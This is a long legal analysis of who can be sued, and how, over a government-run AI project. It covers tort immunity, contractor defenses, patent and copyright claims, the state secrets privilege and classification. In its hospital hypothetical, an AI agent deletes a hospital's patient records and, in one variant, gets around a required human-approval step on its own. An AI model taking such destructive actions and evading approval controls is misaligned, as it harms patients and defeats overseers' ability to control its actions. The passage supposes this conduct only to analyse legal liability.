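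The Westfall Act leaves room for claims that an official violated the Constitution. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from federal narcotics agents who had searched his home and arrested him, although no statute gave him a right to sue. It allowed two more such claims, in 1979 and 1980, and has refused to go further since. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border accused a Border Patrol agent of using excessive force. The justices held that courts should not create a claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide, and that border security was such a reason. In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), they refused to allow a claim by a prisoner who said that guards had beaten him.

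A case about a secret military AI model would be among the least likely to persuade them to change course. The watched woman could at least allege an illegal search, but the injured man has no constitutional claim, since ordinary negligence does not violate the Constitution. Contino and Kuersten explain that when a plaintiff sues under both the FTCA and *Bivens*, losing the FTCA claim can also end the *Bivens* claim, even if the judge dismissed the former for lack of jurisdiction.

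Nobody can recover damages from a President for official acts. In the leading case, *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), an Air Force analyst sued Richard Nixon. The analyst had told Congress about huge cost overruns on a transport plane and later lost his job. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a President has absolute immunity from such suits for acts within the "outer perimeter" of his official responsibility. Ordering the government to train or deploy a model would fall well within that perimeter. Separate rules govern the prosecution of a former President.

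### Suing the company that built the model

The FTCA does not make the government liable for the negligence of independent contractors, so their victims have to sue the contractors. Most courts distinguish a contractor from an employee by how far the government controls the details of the work. A lab that decides for itself how to train a model for an agency is a contractor. If federal managers take over and direct its researchers from day to day, the researchers begin to look like government employees. Nationalization could therefore hurt the injured man's case, because he would be suing the government, which has a great deal of immunity, instead of the lab, which has none.

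The company has its own defenses, the oldest of which comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor building dikes in the Missouri River for the government had washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farmland. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable, because the government had validly authorized the work and the contractor had done what it was told.

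Contractors called this "derivative sovereign immunity", a label the Supreme Court rejected in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 2026, reproduced by FindLaw). GEO runs an immigration detention center in Colorado. Detainees had to clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and could earn a dollar a day for other work. One of them sued over both policies. GEO argued that the government had authorized the policies, but the trial judge found nothing in the contract that instructed GEO to adopt them. GEO wanted to appeal before trial.

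Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a contractor that loses a *Yearsley* defense before trial has to go through the trial before it can appeal. An immunity protects even a defendant who broke the law, but *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully, so *Yearsley* provides an ordinary defense. No justice dissented from the result.

The ruling could be important for an AI project because a lab that relies on *Yearsley* has to show both that the government's order was valid and that the lab obeyed it. The injured man could therefore get a judge to examine the project's legality by suing the company, even if he could not sue the government. A company under a DPA order could also argue that the statute's own liability shield protects it.

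Contractors that supply equipment may have another defense, from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. The Court contrasted this with a contract for an air conditioner that specifies only the cooling capacity. The maker can meet that contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires, so an injured person can sue if the maker leaves the feature out.

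An AI model is usually more like the air conditioner. An agency can specify what it wants a model to be able to do, but nobody can precisely specify the billions of numbers that training produces. The defense would be stronger if the agency had told the lab to remove a particular safeguard and the lab had warned it of the risks.

The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of *Boyle* in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor at Bagram, a US base in Afghanistan, made a bomb there. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted the bomber, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. He couldn't sue the government, so he sued Fluor, the main contractor, for negligence under South Carolina law. The Army's investigation had found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor had not supervised the bomber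 properly and had let him check out tools he didn't need for his job.

The lower courts threw out the suit because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in April. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the FTCA's exception for combatant activities protects the government, not its contractors, and that *Boyle* helps a contractor only when the government directed the conduct the plaintiff complains of. Here the contractor had allegedly ignored the military's instructions. Thomas added that Congress has expressly protected contractors when it wanted to, citing the law on atomic tests among his examples.

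Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that states have no business regulating a base in a war zone. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the military, which had cleared a former Taliban member to work there. A jury might then have to judge military decisions, and Fluor's lawyers might demand sensitive documents. This objection is serious for AI because a lab sued over a military model would have every reason to point to what the Pentagon ordered, and much of the evidence would be secret. The majority answered that Congress can step in if it doesn't like the result. Contractors were expected to rethink how they price such risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

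### Patents and copyrights

A patent or copyright owner can normally ask a judge to stop an infringer. But under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, if the infringement is for the government and the government has authorized or consented to it, the owner can only sue the United States for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims.

A recent patent case shows how much this helps contractors. The Arltons, two inventors, developed a type of drone with two rotors on one axis under small-business research contracts with the military. The government later gave follow-on work to a different company, AeroVironment, which helped build NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, and a copy for use on Earth. The Arltons sued AeroVironment. Crouch reports in *Patent Suit Over NASA's Mars Helicopter Blocked by Government Contractor Immunity* that an appeals court ruled for the company in February 2026 because section 1498 covered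 both aircraft. The Arltons' only remedy was to seek a reasonable royalty from the government.

In copyright cases, the section expressly covers corporations that the United States owns or controls, so it would apply to a nationalized lab. Authors who objected to the use of their books to train the government's model could not get a court order to stop the training. The lab's former owner might also sue under the section if the government copied its software without permission, though it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. The former owner would have to bring a takings claim for the loss of the company itself.

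Such an owner cannot be sure how much to expect, as the 4DD case shows. The law firm Wiley describes it in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026). In 2013 the Pentagon licensed a limited number of copies of the program TETRA from the software developer 4DD. The main contractor then made thousands of unauthorized copies. When 4DD complained, the government paid about $1.7 million for extra licenses. But while the two sides were still negotiating, an official ordered the deletion of every copy the government held. A judge later penalized the government roughly $1.1 million for destroying the evidence.

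4DD claimed more than $5 billion, based on the prices in its license. The judge instead estimated what the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated in advance over copying on this scale, and awarded $12.7 million, about a quarter of one percent of the claim. In July 2026 an appeals court approved this method but vacated the award, because the judge had given weight to the Pentagon's later decision to abandon the program, which nobody could have foreseen at the time of the hypothetical negotiation. The lower court must now recalculate the award, which may be higher. Someone who owns software used in a secret government model might not get this far, since secrecy ended a different software suit in 2026.

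### An agent that damages a hospital

Suppose a federal cybersecurity agency uses an AI agent, a model that can take actions on computers by itself, to find and repair weaknesses in hospital networks. The agent deletes the patient records of a private hospital in Ohio. The hospital has to turn patients away for a week, and it sues for its losses.

Agency staff trained and deployed the agent and broke no specific rule. The hospital has to sue the United States under the FTCA. It will argue that the staff should not have let the agent change live systems without a person's approval. The government will reply that the staff had to weigh the risk of mistakes against the risk that hackers would get in first, and it will probably win. The hospital's best hope is to find an act of simple carelessness, such as a technician typing the wrong network address.

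If a binding agency rule had required a human to approve every deletion, and an employee had switched off the approval step to save time, the exception would not apply, because the employee had no discretion to do that. The hospital would still have to show that the employee was negligent under Ohio law and that an approval step would have prevented the loss. If the rule had only required staff to seek approval where practicable, the employee would have had some discretion, and the hospital would again face the exception.

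The case is harder if every employee followed the rule but the agent broke it by finding a way around the approval step on its own. The hospital would then have to blame the people who designed or supervised the controls, and the government would argue that their choices were discretionary.

If a company trained the agent that the agency deployed, the hospital can also sue the company. *Boyle* is unlikely to protect the company if the agency asked only for a tool that repairs networks, because the company could have included an approval step and still met its contract. But if the agency insisted on an agent with no approval step, despite the company's written warning, the company has a good defense because it built what the government specified. The government also has a good defense, since its decision was discretionary, so the hospital may recover nothing from either.

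The hospital's position is strongest if the company trained and ran the agent under a federal contract that required human approval, and ignored that requirement. The government is not liable for its contractor's negligence, but the company cannot rely on *Yearsley* because it exceeded its authority. After *Hencely*, it would also have trouble arguing that federal law displaces the claim. The company could not avoid the suit even if the agency were part of the military and the country were at war. Congress could still protect the company by passing a law like the one for the atomic tests, which would require the hospital to sue the United States under the FTCA instead.

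## The state secrets privilege

If the agent that deleted the hospital's records also did secret defense work, the hospital would have trouble proving its case even against the company. Most of the proof would be in the contract, the agent's logs and any warnings the company gave, and the government could ask the judge to keep all of these out of court under the state secrets privilege. Lawyers use that name for two doctrines. The *Totten* bar ends a suit because its subject is secret. The *Reynolds* privilege removes particular evidence, and the suit continues if it can proceed without that evidence.

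### Secret agreements

The *Totten* bar comes from a case in which the estate of a man who had spied for the Union in the Civil War sued the government for money it had allegedly promised him (Elsea and Liu, *The State Secrets Privilege*, 2022). The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1876, reasoning that both parties to such a contract had to keep it secret forever and that a trial would inevitably reveal what the law treats as confidential. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), the Court applied the same rule to two people who said that they had spied for the CIA in the Cold War and that the agency owed them support.

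This rule could apply to a researcher who secretly agreed to work on a government model and was never paid, or to a lab that secretly sold the government a copy of its weights. It is a poor fit for the man in the hospital and the woman who thinks the model is watching her, since neither of them agreed to keep anything secret. In *Tenet*, the justices described the suits it covers as ones that succeed only if the plaintiff proves a secret espionage relationship with the government.

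In 2011 the Court extended the idea to a weapons contract, in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Navy had agreed in 1988 to pay $4.8 billion for the development of the A-12, a carrier-based stealth aircraft. By the end of 1990 the contractors were almost two years late and were spending at least $120 million a month. The Navy canceled the contract and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The contractors replied that the government had withheld knowledge of stealth technology that it should have shared with them. No court could test that defense without exposing the technology, so the justices left both sides "where they stood when they knocked on the courthouse door", with the Navy unable to recover its money and the contractors unable to collect any more.

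The justices reasoned that anyone who signs a contract for secret work accepts the risk that a court will be unable to settle a dispute about it. That reasoning would apply to a lab with a classified contract. Applying it to the former owner of a lab that the government seized would be unfair, because he accepted no such risk and leaving the parties where they stood would let the government keep his company. He could argue that the Court was using its power over contract remedies, and that this power has no bearing on a claim for just compensation.

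### The widows' case

The state secrets privilege, which removes evidence from a case, took its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while its crew was testing secret electronic equipment. Three of the dead were civilians, and their widows sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act. They asked for the official accident report and the survivors' statements. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to let him read the documents in private. When it refused, he ruled that the government had been negligent.

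The Supreme Court reversed this ruling without reading the report either. It held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret for national security reasons. The justices thought the widows could manage without the report because the Air Force had offered to let them question the surviving crew. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

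About fifty years later, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report online. It showed that the Air Force had not made engine changes that its own technical orders required to prevent fires. She and other relatives said the report contained nothing about the secret equipment and accused the government of deceiving the Supreme Court. In 2003, the Court refused to reopen the case. Elsea and Liu report that a trial judge then dismissed a new suit, partly because the report might reasonably have revealed something about the Air Force's engineering progress. An appeals court upheld the dismissal.

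The judge had a point, since a rival air force in 1948 might have learned something from an American bomber's maintenance problems. But by that standard, almost any report on an accident with a military machine is a state secret. If the Pentagon investigated the error that put the man in the hospital, its report would be the best evidence of negligence, and the government could say it also revealed how the model works.

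### Claiming the privilege

Only the government can claim the privilege or waive it. The head of the department that controls the information must consider the matter personally and make the claim in writing. Judges have occasionally excused a failure to follow this procedure. In one patent suit by the inventor of a cryptographic device, the head of the National Security Agency had sworn that disclosure would be a crime but had never formally claimed the privilege, and the appeals court thought that requiring a formal claim would achieve little. The government can claim the privilege at any time, even before the defendant has answered the complaint.

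The government can also intervene in a suit between private parties. Cooley's *See You in Court?* (2023) describes a dispute between two contractors, GRID and Quantum Leap Research, that did classified work for the government. GRID's complaint and document requests covered details of that work. The case moved to federal court, where the government claimed the privilege, and GRID gave up. The Intercept's *Restis v. UANI* (2015) reproduces a more unusual order, from a suit against a private group that campaigns against Iran's nuclear program. The judge dismissed the suit at the government's request and refused to make the government tell the plaintiffs more about its reasons. A plaintiff who avoids sovereign immunity by suing the company that built a model can therefore still be blocked by the state secrets privilege.

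Once the government has properly claimed the privilege, the judge decides whether disclosing the evidence would pose a reasonable danger to national security. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge examines the claim, and she may read the evidence in private if the case depends on it. But the Supreme Court has said that she should not insist on seeing it if the official's explanation is enough to show that the danger is real. The privilege is absolute once it applies, so the plaintiff's need cannot outweigh a valid claim.

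### How a case ends without the evidence

The judge then has to decide whether the case can proceed without the privileged evidence. She may dismiss it if the plaintiff can no longer prove his claim, if the defendant has lost the evidence for a valid defense, or if the secret and public facts are so closely connected that any trial would risk revealing the secrets. Trenga (2018), a federal judge, wrote that a successful claim of privilege will typically end a case regardless of its merits.

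Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said that the CIA had mistaken him for somebody else, flown him from Macedonia to a prison in Afghanistan and held him there for months. He sued the agency's former director and several companies. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit in 2007, even though the President had already publicly acknowledged that the CIA held prisoners abroad. The court reasoned that El-Masri would have to prove how the CIA staffed and supervised its most sensitive operations, and that the defendants would need the same kind of secret evidence to answer him. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights, which had no state secrets privilege to apply, accepted his account and ruled against Macedonia.

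In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men alleged that Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, had planned the flights that took them to secret detention and torture. The appeals court assumed that they might be able to make out a case with public evidence, but it dismissed the suit by six votes to five because it saw no way to try the company's part in the flights without an unjustifiable risk of revealing state secrets. The dissenters thought dismissal was premature because the company had not even answered the complaint.

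A contractor that built an AI model could benefit if the privilege excludes its own evidence. Suppose the injured man sues the lab, and the lab relies on *Boyle*, saying that the Pentagon specified the dangerous feature despite the lab's warning. If the specification and the warning are both secret, the lab cannot present this defense, and the judge may dismiss the suit because a trial would be unfair to the lab, without finding out whether the lab gave the warning.

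### Must the judge find out whether the defense is true?

The Supreme Court has so far avoided answering that question, which could decide the watched woman's case. It arose in *FBI v. Fazaga*, in which three Muslim men in Southern California said that the FBI had paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to spy on people because of their religion. In 2012 a judge dismissed most of their claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege* quotes his concern that continuing the lawsuit would risk exposing whom the FBI was investigating and how.

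The men first argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) replaced the privilege with its own procedure, in which judges privately review secret surveillance material to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. In 2022 a unanimous Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Alito wrote that Congress would have to use clear language to limit the privilege, and the Act did not mention it.

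The case returned to the appeals court, which revived some of the claims in December 2024. In *Reversal of State-Secrets Dismissal*, Judge Berzon (2024) accepted that the government had properly claimed the privilege but thought it had not yet shown that it would lose a valid defense. To show that, the government might have to let a judge review the secret evidence and decide whether the defense would succeed. In Sauer, Shumate and colleagues' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the government asked the Supreme Court to reject any such requirement. According to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026), the government argued that privileged information should be excluded from the case entirely and that a judge should not use it to decide who wins.

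The government's view has some basis in *Reynolds*, which treats privileged evidence as unavailable to everyone. It is also somewhat unfair to rule against plaintiffs on evidence they cannot see. But these plaintiffs would have lost anyway if the government prevailed, and the court's private review of the evidence at least gave them a chance. If any plausible defense were enough, the government could end almost every surveillance case by describing one. The Supreme Court used the word "plausible" in *General Dynamics*, but it was discussing contractors who had taken on the risk.

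On April 6, 2026, the justices vacated the appeals court's ruling without choosing between these views. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al. v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2026) sends the case back to the trial judge because of "recent factual developments". Monteilh had withdrawn his account of religious targeting, and the government said he now claimed to have organized the lawsuit as revenge for his imprisonment. The Department of Justice had warned that the 2024 ruling would seriously weaken the privilege. The watched woman can no longer rely on that ruling, though another court could still adopt its reasoning.

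### Withholding facts from the judge

In March 2025, the government claimed the privilege when Judge James Boasberg asked whether officials had disobeyed his order to stop flights deporting Venezuelans to El Salvador. It refused to tell him anything more and supported its claim with sworn statements by three cabinet officials, according to *Administration invokes state secrets privilege to shield info on deportation flights* (Faulders and Charalambous, 2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that foreign partners would be less willing to work with the United States if details could get out (quoted by KEYT). The Justice Department added that the court "lacks competence" to deal with these concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ invoking state secrets privilege to deny Boasberg information in deportation case*. NPR (2025) reported law professor Ashley Deeks's view that the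 claim was unusual because it responded to questions from the judge himself, not from opposing lawyers.

The government made another such claim that spring in the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador by mistake. Judge Paula Xinis had ordered it to facilitate his return and wanted to know what it had done. His lawyer said the government had labeled 1,140 documents privileged, according to ABC7's *'Significant harm' to nat'l security if info about Abrego Garcia case released*. Xinis called the government's explanation inadequate and said it amounted to "take my word for it", as Marshall Independent's *Judge* (2025) reports. She had still not ruled on the claim when she later released some of the court's records, according to The Republic's *Unsealed records in Abrego Garcia case offer few details that are new*.

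Both judges were trying to check whether the government had obeyed their orders. A judge who ordered the Energy Department to stop a training run would have to do the same. She would need to know which computers were running and what they were doing, and the department would want to keep that secret.

### The suit over target-detection software

The closest precedent for an AI project is a suit that the government defeated in mid-2026 by invoking the privilege. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the suit concerned a patent and a copyright on "object-based identification software". Morgan Lewis' *From Critical Materials to Bid Protests, Contractors Face New Supply Chain* (2026) adds that the suit had lasted ten years in the Court of Federal Claims and that the software related to geospatial intelligence. Neither names the parties, but the case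 is very probably *Geospatial Technology Associates v. United States*, which began in 2016 and matches the description.

The company's president, William Basener, had worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images. The patent covers a way to find objects in images that record many wavelengths of light. Griggsby (2021) explains in *Geospatial Technology Associates, LLC v. United States* that the method scores each pixel on its resemblance to a target, then compares the best pixels with their surroundings and scores the whole object. The company said that the Army, the Air Force and Basener's former agency had used its software without permission. It sought compensation under section 1498, so sovereign immunity did not bar the claim.

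The privilege remained an issue in the case for years. A scheduling order, U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Geospatial Technology Associates, LLC v. The United States* (2021), shows that the government asked for more time to decide whether to claim it. In May 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the suit on other grounds and told both sides to prepare for trial, according to Crowell & Moring's *Contractor's Copyright Infringement Claims Raise Issues That "Must be Addressed at Trial"* (2024). No trial followed. Morgan Lewis reports that the government had successfully claimed the privilege, beginning in 2021, over intelligence capabilities, research and development, what the software did, military systems and geospatial data. The court tried for several years to exclude those matters and preserve the rest of the case, but finally concluded that the government could not properly defend itself without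 them and that a trial would carry an unacceptable risk of disclosure.

These categories would cover most of what anyone could want to know about a military AI model. The plaintiff also knew its own software thoroughly and had a statute that entitled it to compensation if it was right, advantages that the injured man and the watched woman would lack. Still, the court did not dismiss the case as soon as the government claimed the privilege, and Morgan Lewis sees no material change in the legal standard.

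An earlier patent suit over the F-22 fighter shows how a court can decide part of a case without secret evidence. According to Justia's *Zoltek Corp. v. United States* (2016), the government claimed the privilege over evidence of infringement, so the trial court first considered whether the patent was valid, which did not depend on secrets. The appeals court approved of taking up validity first, although it disagreed with the trial court's conclusion. The former owner of a seized lab could ask for something similar. A judge could decide from public evidence that he owned the company and that the government took it, and could perhaps value it as of the day before the seizure.

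### Which facts about an AI project are state secrets

Marking a document classified does not by itself make it privileged. The appeals court in *Jeppesen* said that treating the executive's marking as conclusive would trivialize the judge's role. The government has to show a reasonable danger from disclosure in each case. It will often succeed, but a department could not protect its safety rules just by classifying them.

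The government can most easily justify withholding the model's weights. Anyone who copied them could run the model, so a judge is unlikely to order their release to a plaintiff. Few plaintiffs need them, though. A person injured by the model's use needs to know what the model did and who approved its use. The weights would matter more to a lab that accused the government of copying its model, since an expert would have to compare the two models' weights.

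The government could probably also protect a military model's capabilities, for the same reason it could protect stealth technology. Some of the model's uses would be easier to protect than others. Whom the government uses it to watch, and how, is close to the information the judge protected in *Fazaga*. But if an agency has announced that it uses a model to repair hospital networks, it can hardly call that fact a secret, even if some of the techniques are secret.

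Outsiders may already know or be able to guess facts about a project's computing power, because a large data center shows up in satellite photographs and uses a great deal of electricity. Just Security argues that the privilege covers only actual secrets and so could not cover much of what the government withheld about the deportations to El Salvador. The principle is sound, but *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) limits its use. A prisoner at Guantanamo wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and the European Court of Human Rights had already concluded that the prison was there. The Supreme Court held that the government could still refuse to confirm the location, and that the contractors' testimony would amount to confirmation. Much of the Court's reasoning concerned keeping the trust of foreign intelligence services, which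 would be less relevant to a data center in Virginia.

Safety-test results are the hardest category, and the one that the resident and the injured man need most. A report explaining how to make a military model ignore its instructions would be useful to an enemy, but it might also show that staff knew of a dangerous fault and deployed the model anyway. A judge could try to separate the two by allowing disclosure of whether and when staff ran a required test and whether the model passed, but not of the test's method, which would reveal much more to an enemy. The government would reply that even disclosing a failure reveals a weakness, and that may be true for a weapon in use.

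The government cannot claim that a project's existence is secret once it has announced the project, as it did with the Genesis Mission. If it has announced nothing, it may refuse to confirm or deny that a model exists, and the watched woman then cannot prove who or what was watching her. A general announcement of the project would help her only a little, as El-Masri found.

### How closely judges check

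Critics' main complaint is that judges accept the government's word. In *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2019), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that she could decide the evidence was privileged without examining it. The remaining plaintiff was an American journalist who believed that his own government was trying to kill him in Syria. The judge dismissed his suit, and an appeals court later ordered it dismissed for lack of standing instead. Critics' favorite example is the accident report in *Reynolds*, because the justices could have read it quickly but did not.

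The government answers that a judge who does read a document may not see why it is dangerous, because facts that look innocent one by one can reveal a secret when a foreign analyst puts them together. Lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory. Elsea and Liu note that it makes some judges reluctant to release even a redacted document. The argument has real force for AI because researchers can estimate how capable a model is from the amount of computing used to train it, and they can estimate that amount from a site's power use and the length of the training run. An electricity bill and the run's start and end dates might therefore reveal a good deal about the model's capability.

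The mosaic argument also has no obvious limit, since any fact could be part of some mosaic. A judge can reasonably ask the government to explain in private which facts an enemy would combine and what the enemy would learn. Some judges do resist the government's secrecy claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* describes one who refused to dismiss a challenge to the no-fly list, although the Attorney General had formally claimed the privilege.

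In a September 2009 policy, the Justice Department promised not to defend claims of privilege made to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Under the policy, it may refer credible complaints to an inspector general if secrecy keeps them out of court. The department also promised regular reports to Congress. As of 2015, the Federation of American Scientists knew of no such referral, and the department had sent Congress no report since April 2011.

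### Other ways to handle secret evidence

Some critics want courts to return to an older practice. A Georgetown law professor's brief, *Amicus Brief of Professor Laura K. Donohue*, argues that early American courts mostly excluded the secret evidence and let the case continue, and that between *Reynolds* and 1978 courts did not dismiss suits on the basis of the privilege. Returning to that practice would help plaintiffs with plenty of public evidence, such as the five men in *Jeppesen*, but not those whose proof is all in government files.

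A federal judge tried a bolder method in the Horn case. Richard Horn, an American drug enforcement agent in Burma, accused a diplomat and a CIA officer of eavesdropping on him. The government claimed the privilege, and the trial judge dismissed the suit. After an appeals court revived part of it in 2007, the judge learned that the CIA officer had not been undercover for years and that the government had let the court believe he still was. In 2009 the judge decided to borrow from the statute on secret evidence in criminal trials. Lawyers with security clearances would use the classified facts, and he would approve substitutes for those facts in the public record. The government appealed, then settled for $3 million, and the judge vacated his order. Other courts can copy his method but do not have to.

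The method works better in prosecutions because the judge can dismiss the charges if the government refuses to disclose what the judge thinks a fair trial requires. In a civil suit against the government, dismissal is what the government wants, so the judge needs a different penalty, such as treating the disputed fact as proved.

The State Secrets Protection Act, which senators introduced in 2008 and again in 2009 but Congress never passed, would have set rules for how judges handle the privilege. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the Bush administration had claimed the privilege in over 25 percent more cases a year than earlier administrations, and had sought dismissal in over 90 percent more. *Privilege-Wise and Patent (and Trade Secret) Foolish?* (2009) repeats his figures. Under the Senate bill, judges would have had to look at the evidence itself, while still giving substantial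 weight to the government's view of the danger. Where possible, the government would have had to supply a substitute, such as a summary. If the government was the defendant and refused a judge's order to supply one, the judge would have decided the point in the plaintiff's favor. A judge could have dismissed a case only if no substitute was possible and continuing the case would substantially impair a valid defense.

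Whether Congress could impose such rules depends partly on where the privilege comes from. Congress can change the privilege if judges created it as a rule of evidence, but has less room if it comes from the President's constitutional powers. *Update on State Secrets Litigation Under the Trump Administration* describes a ruling in which an appeals court called the privilege a rule of evidence with constitutional overtones. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *Fazaga* but did not decide where the privilege comes from. A bill that expressly addressed the privilege would at least meet the Court's requirement of clear language.

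Britain lets the judge consider secret evidence in a closed procedure. Its Supreme Court held in 2011 that judges could not adopt such a procedure for ordinary damages claims on their own authority, and Parliament provided one in the Justice and Security Act 2013. If disclosure would harm national security, and the judge thinks a closed procedure serves the fair and effective administration of justice, the judge hears part of the case without the claimant or her lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, represents her interests. After seeing the secret material, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with her unless the court permits it. If the judge refuses to let the government withhold material and the government still does not disclose it, the judge can order the government to concede the point the material concerns or stop relying on the material.

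In a British court, the watched woman would have a reasonable chance of getting a judge to find out whether the model exists and whether it was used to watch her, but she might lose without ever learning why. Special advocates have called the procedure unfair and complained that they have little practical ability to call their own evidence. This would seriously handicap the injured man, whose case could depend on why a model made a particular error. His advocate would need an expert who understood such models, held a security clearance and did not work for the project.

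## Classification and access to information about the project

The state secrets privilege matters only after someone sues, but classification can prevent a lawsuit by keeping people from learning that a program exists. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under secret court orders. In June 2013 a newspaper published one of the orders, leaked by a former contractor. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose phone company had received the order, sued within a week. In 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had not authorized the program.

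A project can also stay secret past the deadline for suing. Most claims against the federal government, other than injury claims, must be filed within six years, though a judge may extend the deadline if officials hid the facts.

### Who may classify information

Most classification rests on presidential orders rather than statutes. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, gives the power to classify to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate it. The official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The information must also fall within a list of subjects that includes weapons, intelligence methods and technology related to national security, so a frontier model would easily qualify.

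The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but it gives nobody a right to sue over a violation. If an official stamped a report on a failed safety test "Secret" to protect his own career, the resident could not use the order to get the report released.

The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A private lab's training methods are therefore outside the order unless the lab developed them for the government. Once the government nationalized the lab, it would own the lab's research and could classify it, and the former owner might then need a clearance to read work he had paid for.

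### Clearances for lawyers and experts

The Navy denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State, citing criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance. Granting one requires predicting whether a person might give away secrets, and he thought outsiders were badly placed to judge that prediction and should not review it unless Congress told them to. Judges have since avoided reviewing clearance decisions for the same reasons.

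*Egan* was about a job, but its reasoning gives the government considerable control over who can take part in a lawsuit. A plaintiff's lawyer who wants to see classified evidence needs a clearance, and the executive must also agree that he needs to know the particular information. In 2009 the government found two lawyers for an Islamic charity suitable for clearances in a wiretapping case, then refused to show them the evidence because it thought they had no need to know it.

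The government could also use clearances to punish lawyers. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms that had opposed him or employed his critics. Four of the firms sued, four federal judges ruled the orders unconstitutional, and the government appealed. *Egan* does not clearly protect suspensions like these, which applied to whole firms and were not based on a prediction about any one person.

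Expert witnesses may be harder to find than lawyers. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to testify either work for labs that sell to the government or are foreign citizens, who normally cannot get a security clearance. An expert who holds a clearance could lose both it and their career, and a judge would be unlikely to review the decision.

### Making private research secret

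Nuclear research is the main exception to the rule that the government classifies only its own information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing the material for them, and in 1954 Congress added weapon design. Such data is restricted even if no official has marked it, which is why people call it "born secret". A physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home has created restricted data, and commits a crime by passing it on with intent to injure the United States or help another country.

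A second exception applies to patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defense agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. Violating it can lead to prison and loss of the patent. Inventors who comply can claim compensation for the damage the order causes. About 6,000 such orders were in force in the early 2020s. The orders would cover few of the most valuable AI methods, because labs tend to keep those as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

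Only one court has ruled directly on born-secret data and free speech, in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had put it together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that his sources made no difference, and a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

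### Would a similar scheme for AI survive the First Amendment?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider whether Congress could classify AI research as it did nuclear research. Their doubts about the legality of classifying dangerous research deserve some weight because they think it is sound policy.

Mark and Scher argue that the executive has no power to classify private AI research today and that courts would require a clear statute granting it. They add that the Constitution's protection of free speech would limit such a statute. They expect judges to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and argue about, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, in which a mathematician won the right to publish an encryption program, though that ruling binds no other court. If they are right, the government could more easily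 stop a lab from releasing its model than stop its researchers from publishing how they trained it.

An order against publishing the paper would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech in advance rather than a punishment afterward. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat his phrase as the test. In September 2025, they doubted that the government could meet it for AI, since AI had shown nothing comparable to the destruction of cities by nuclear weapons.

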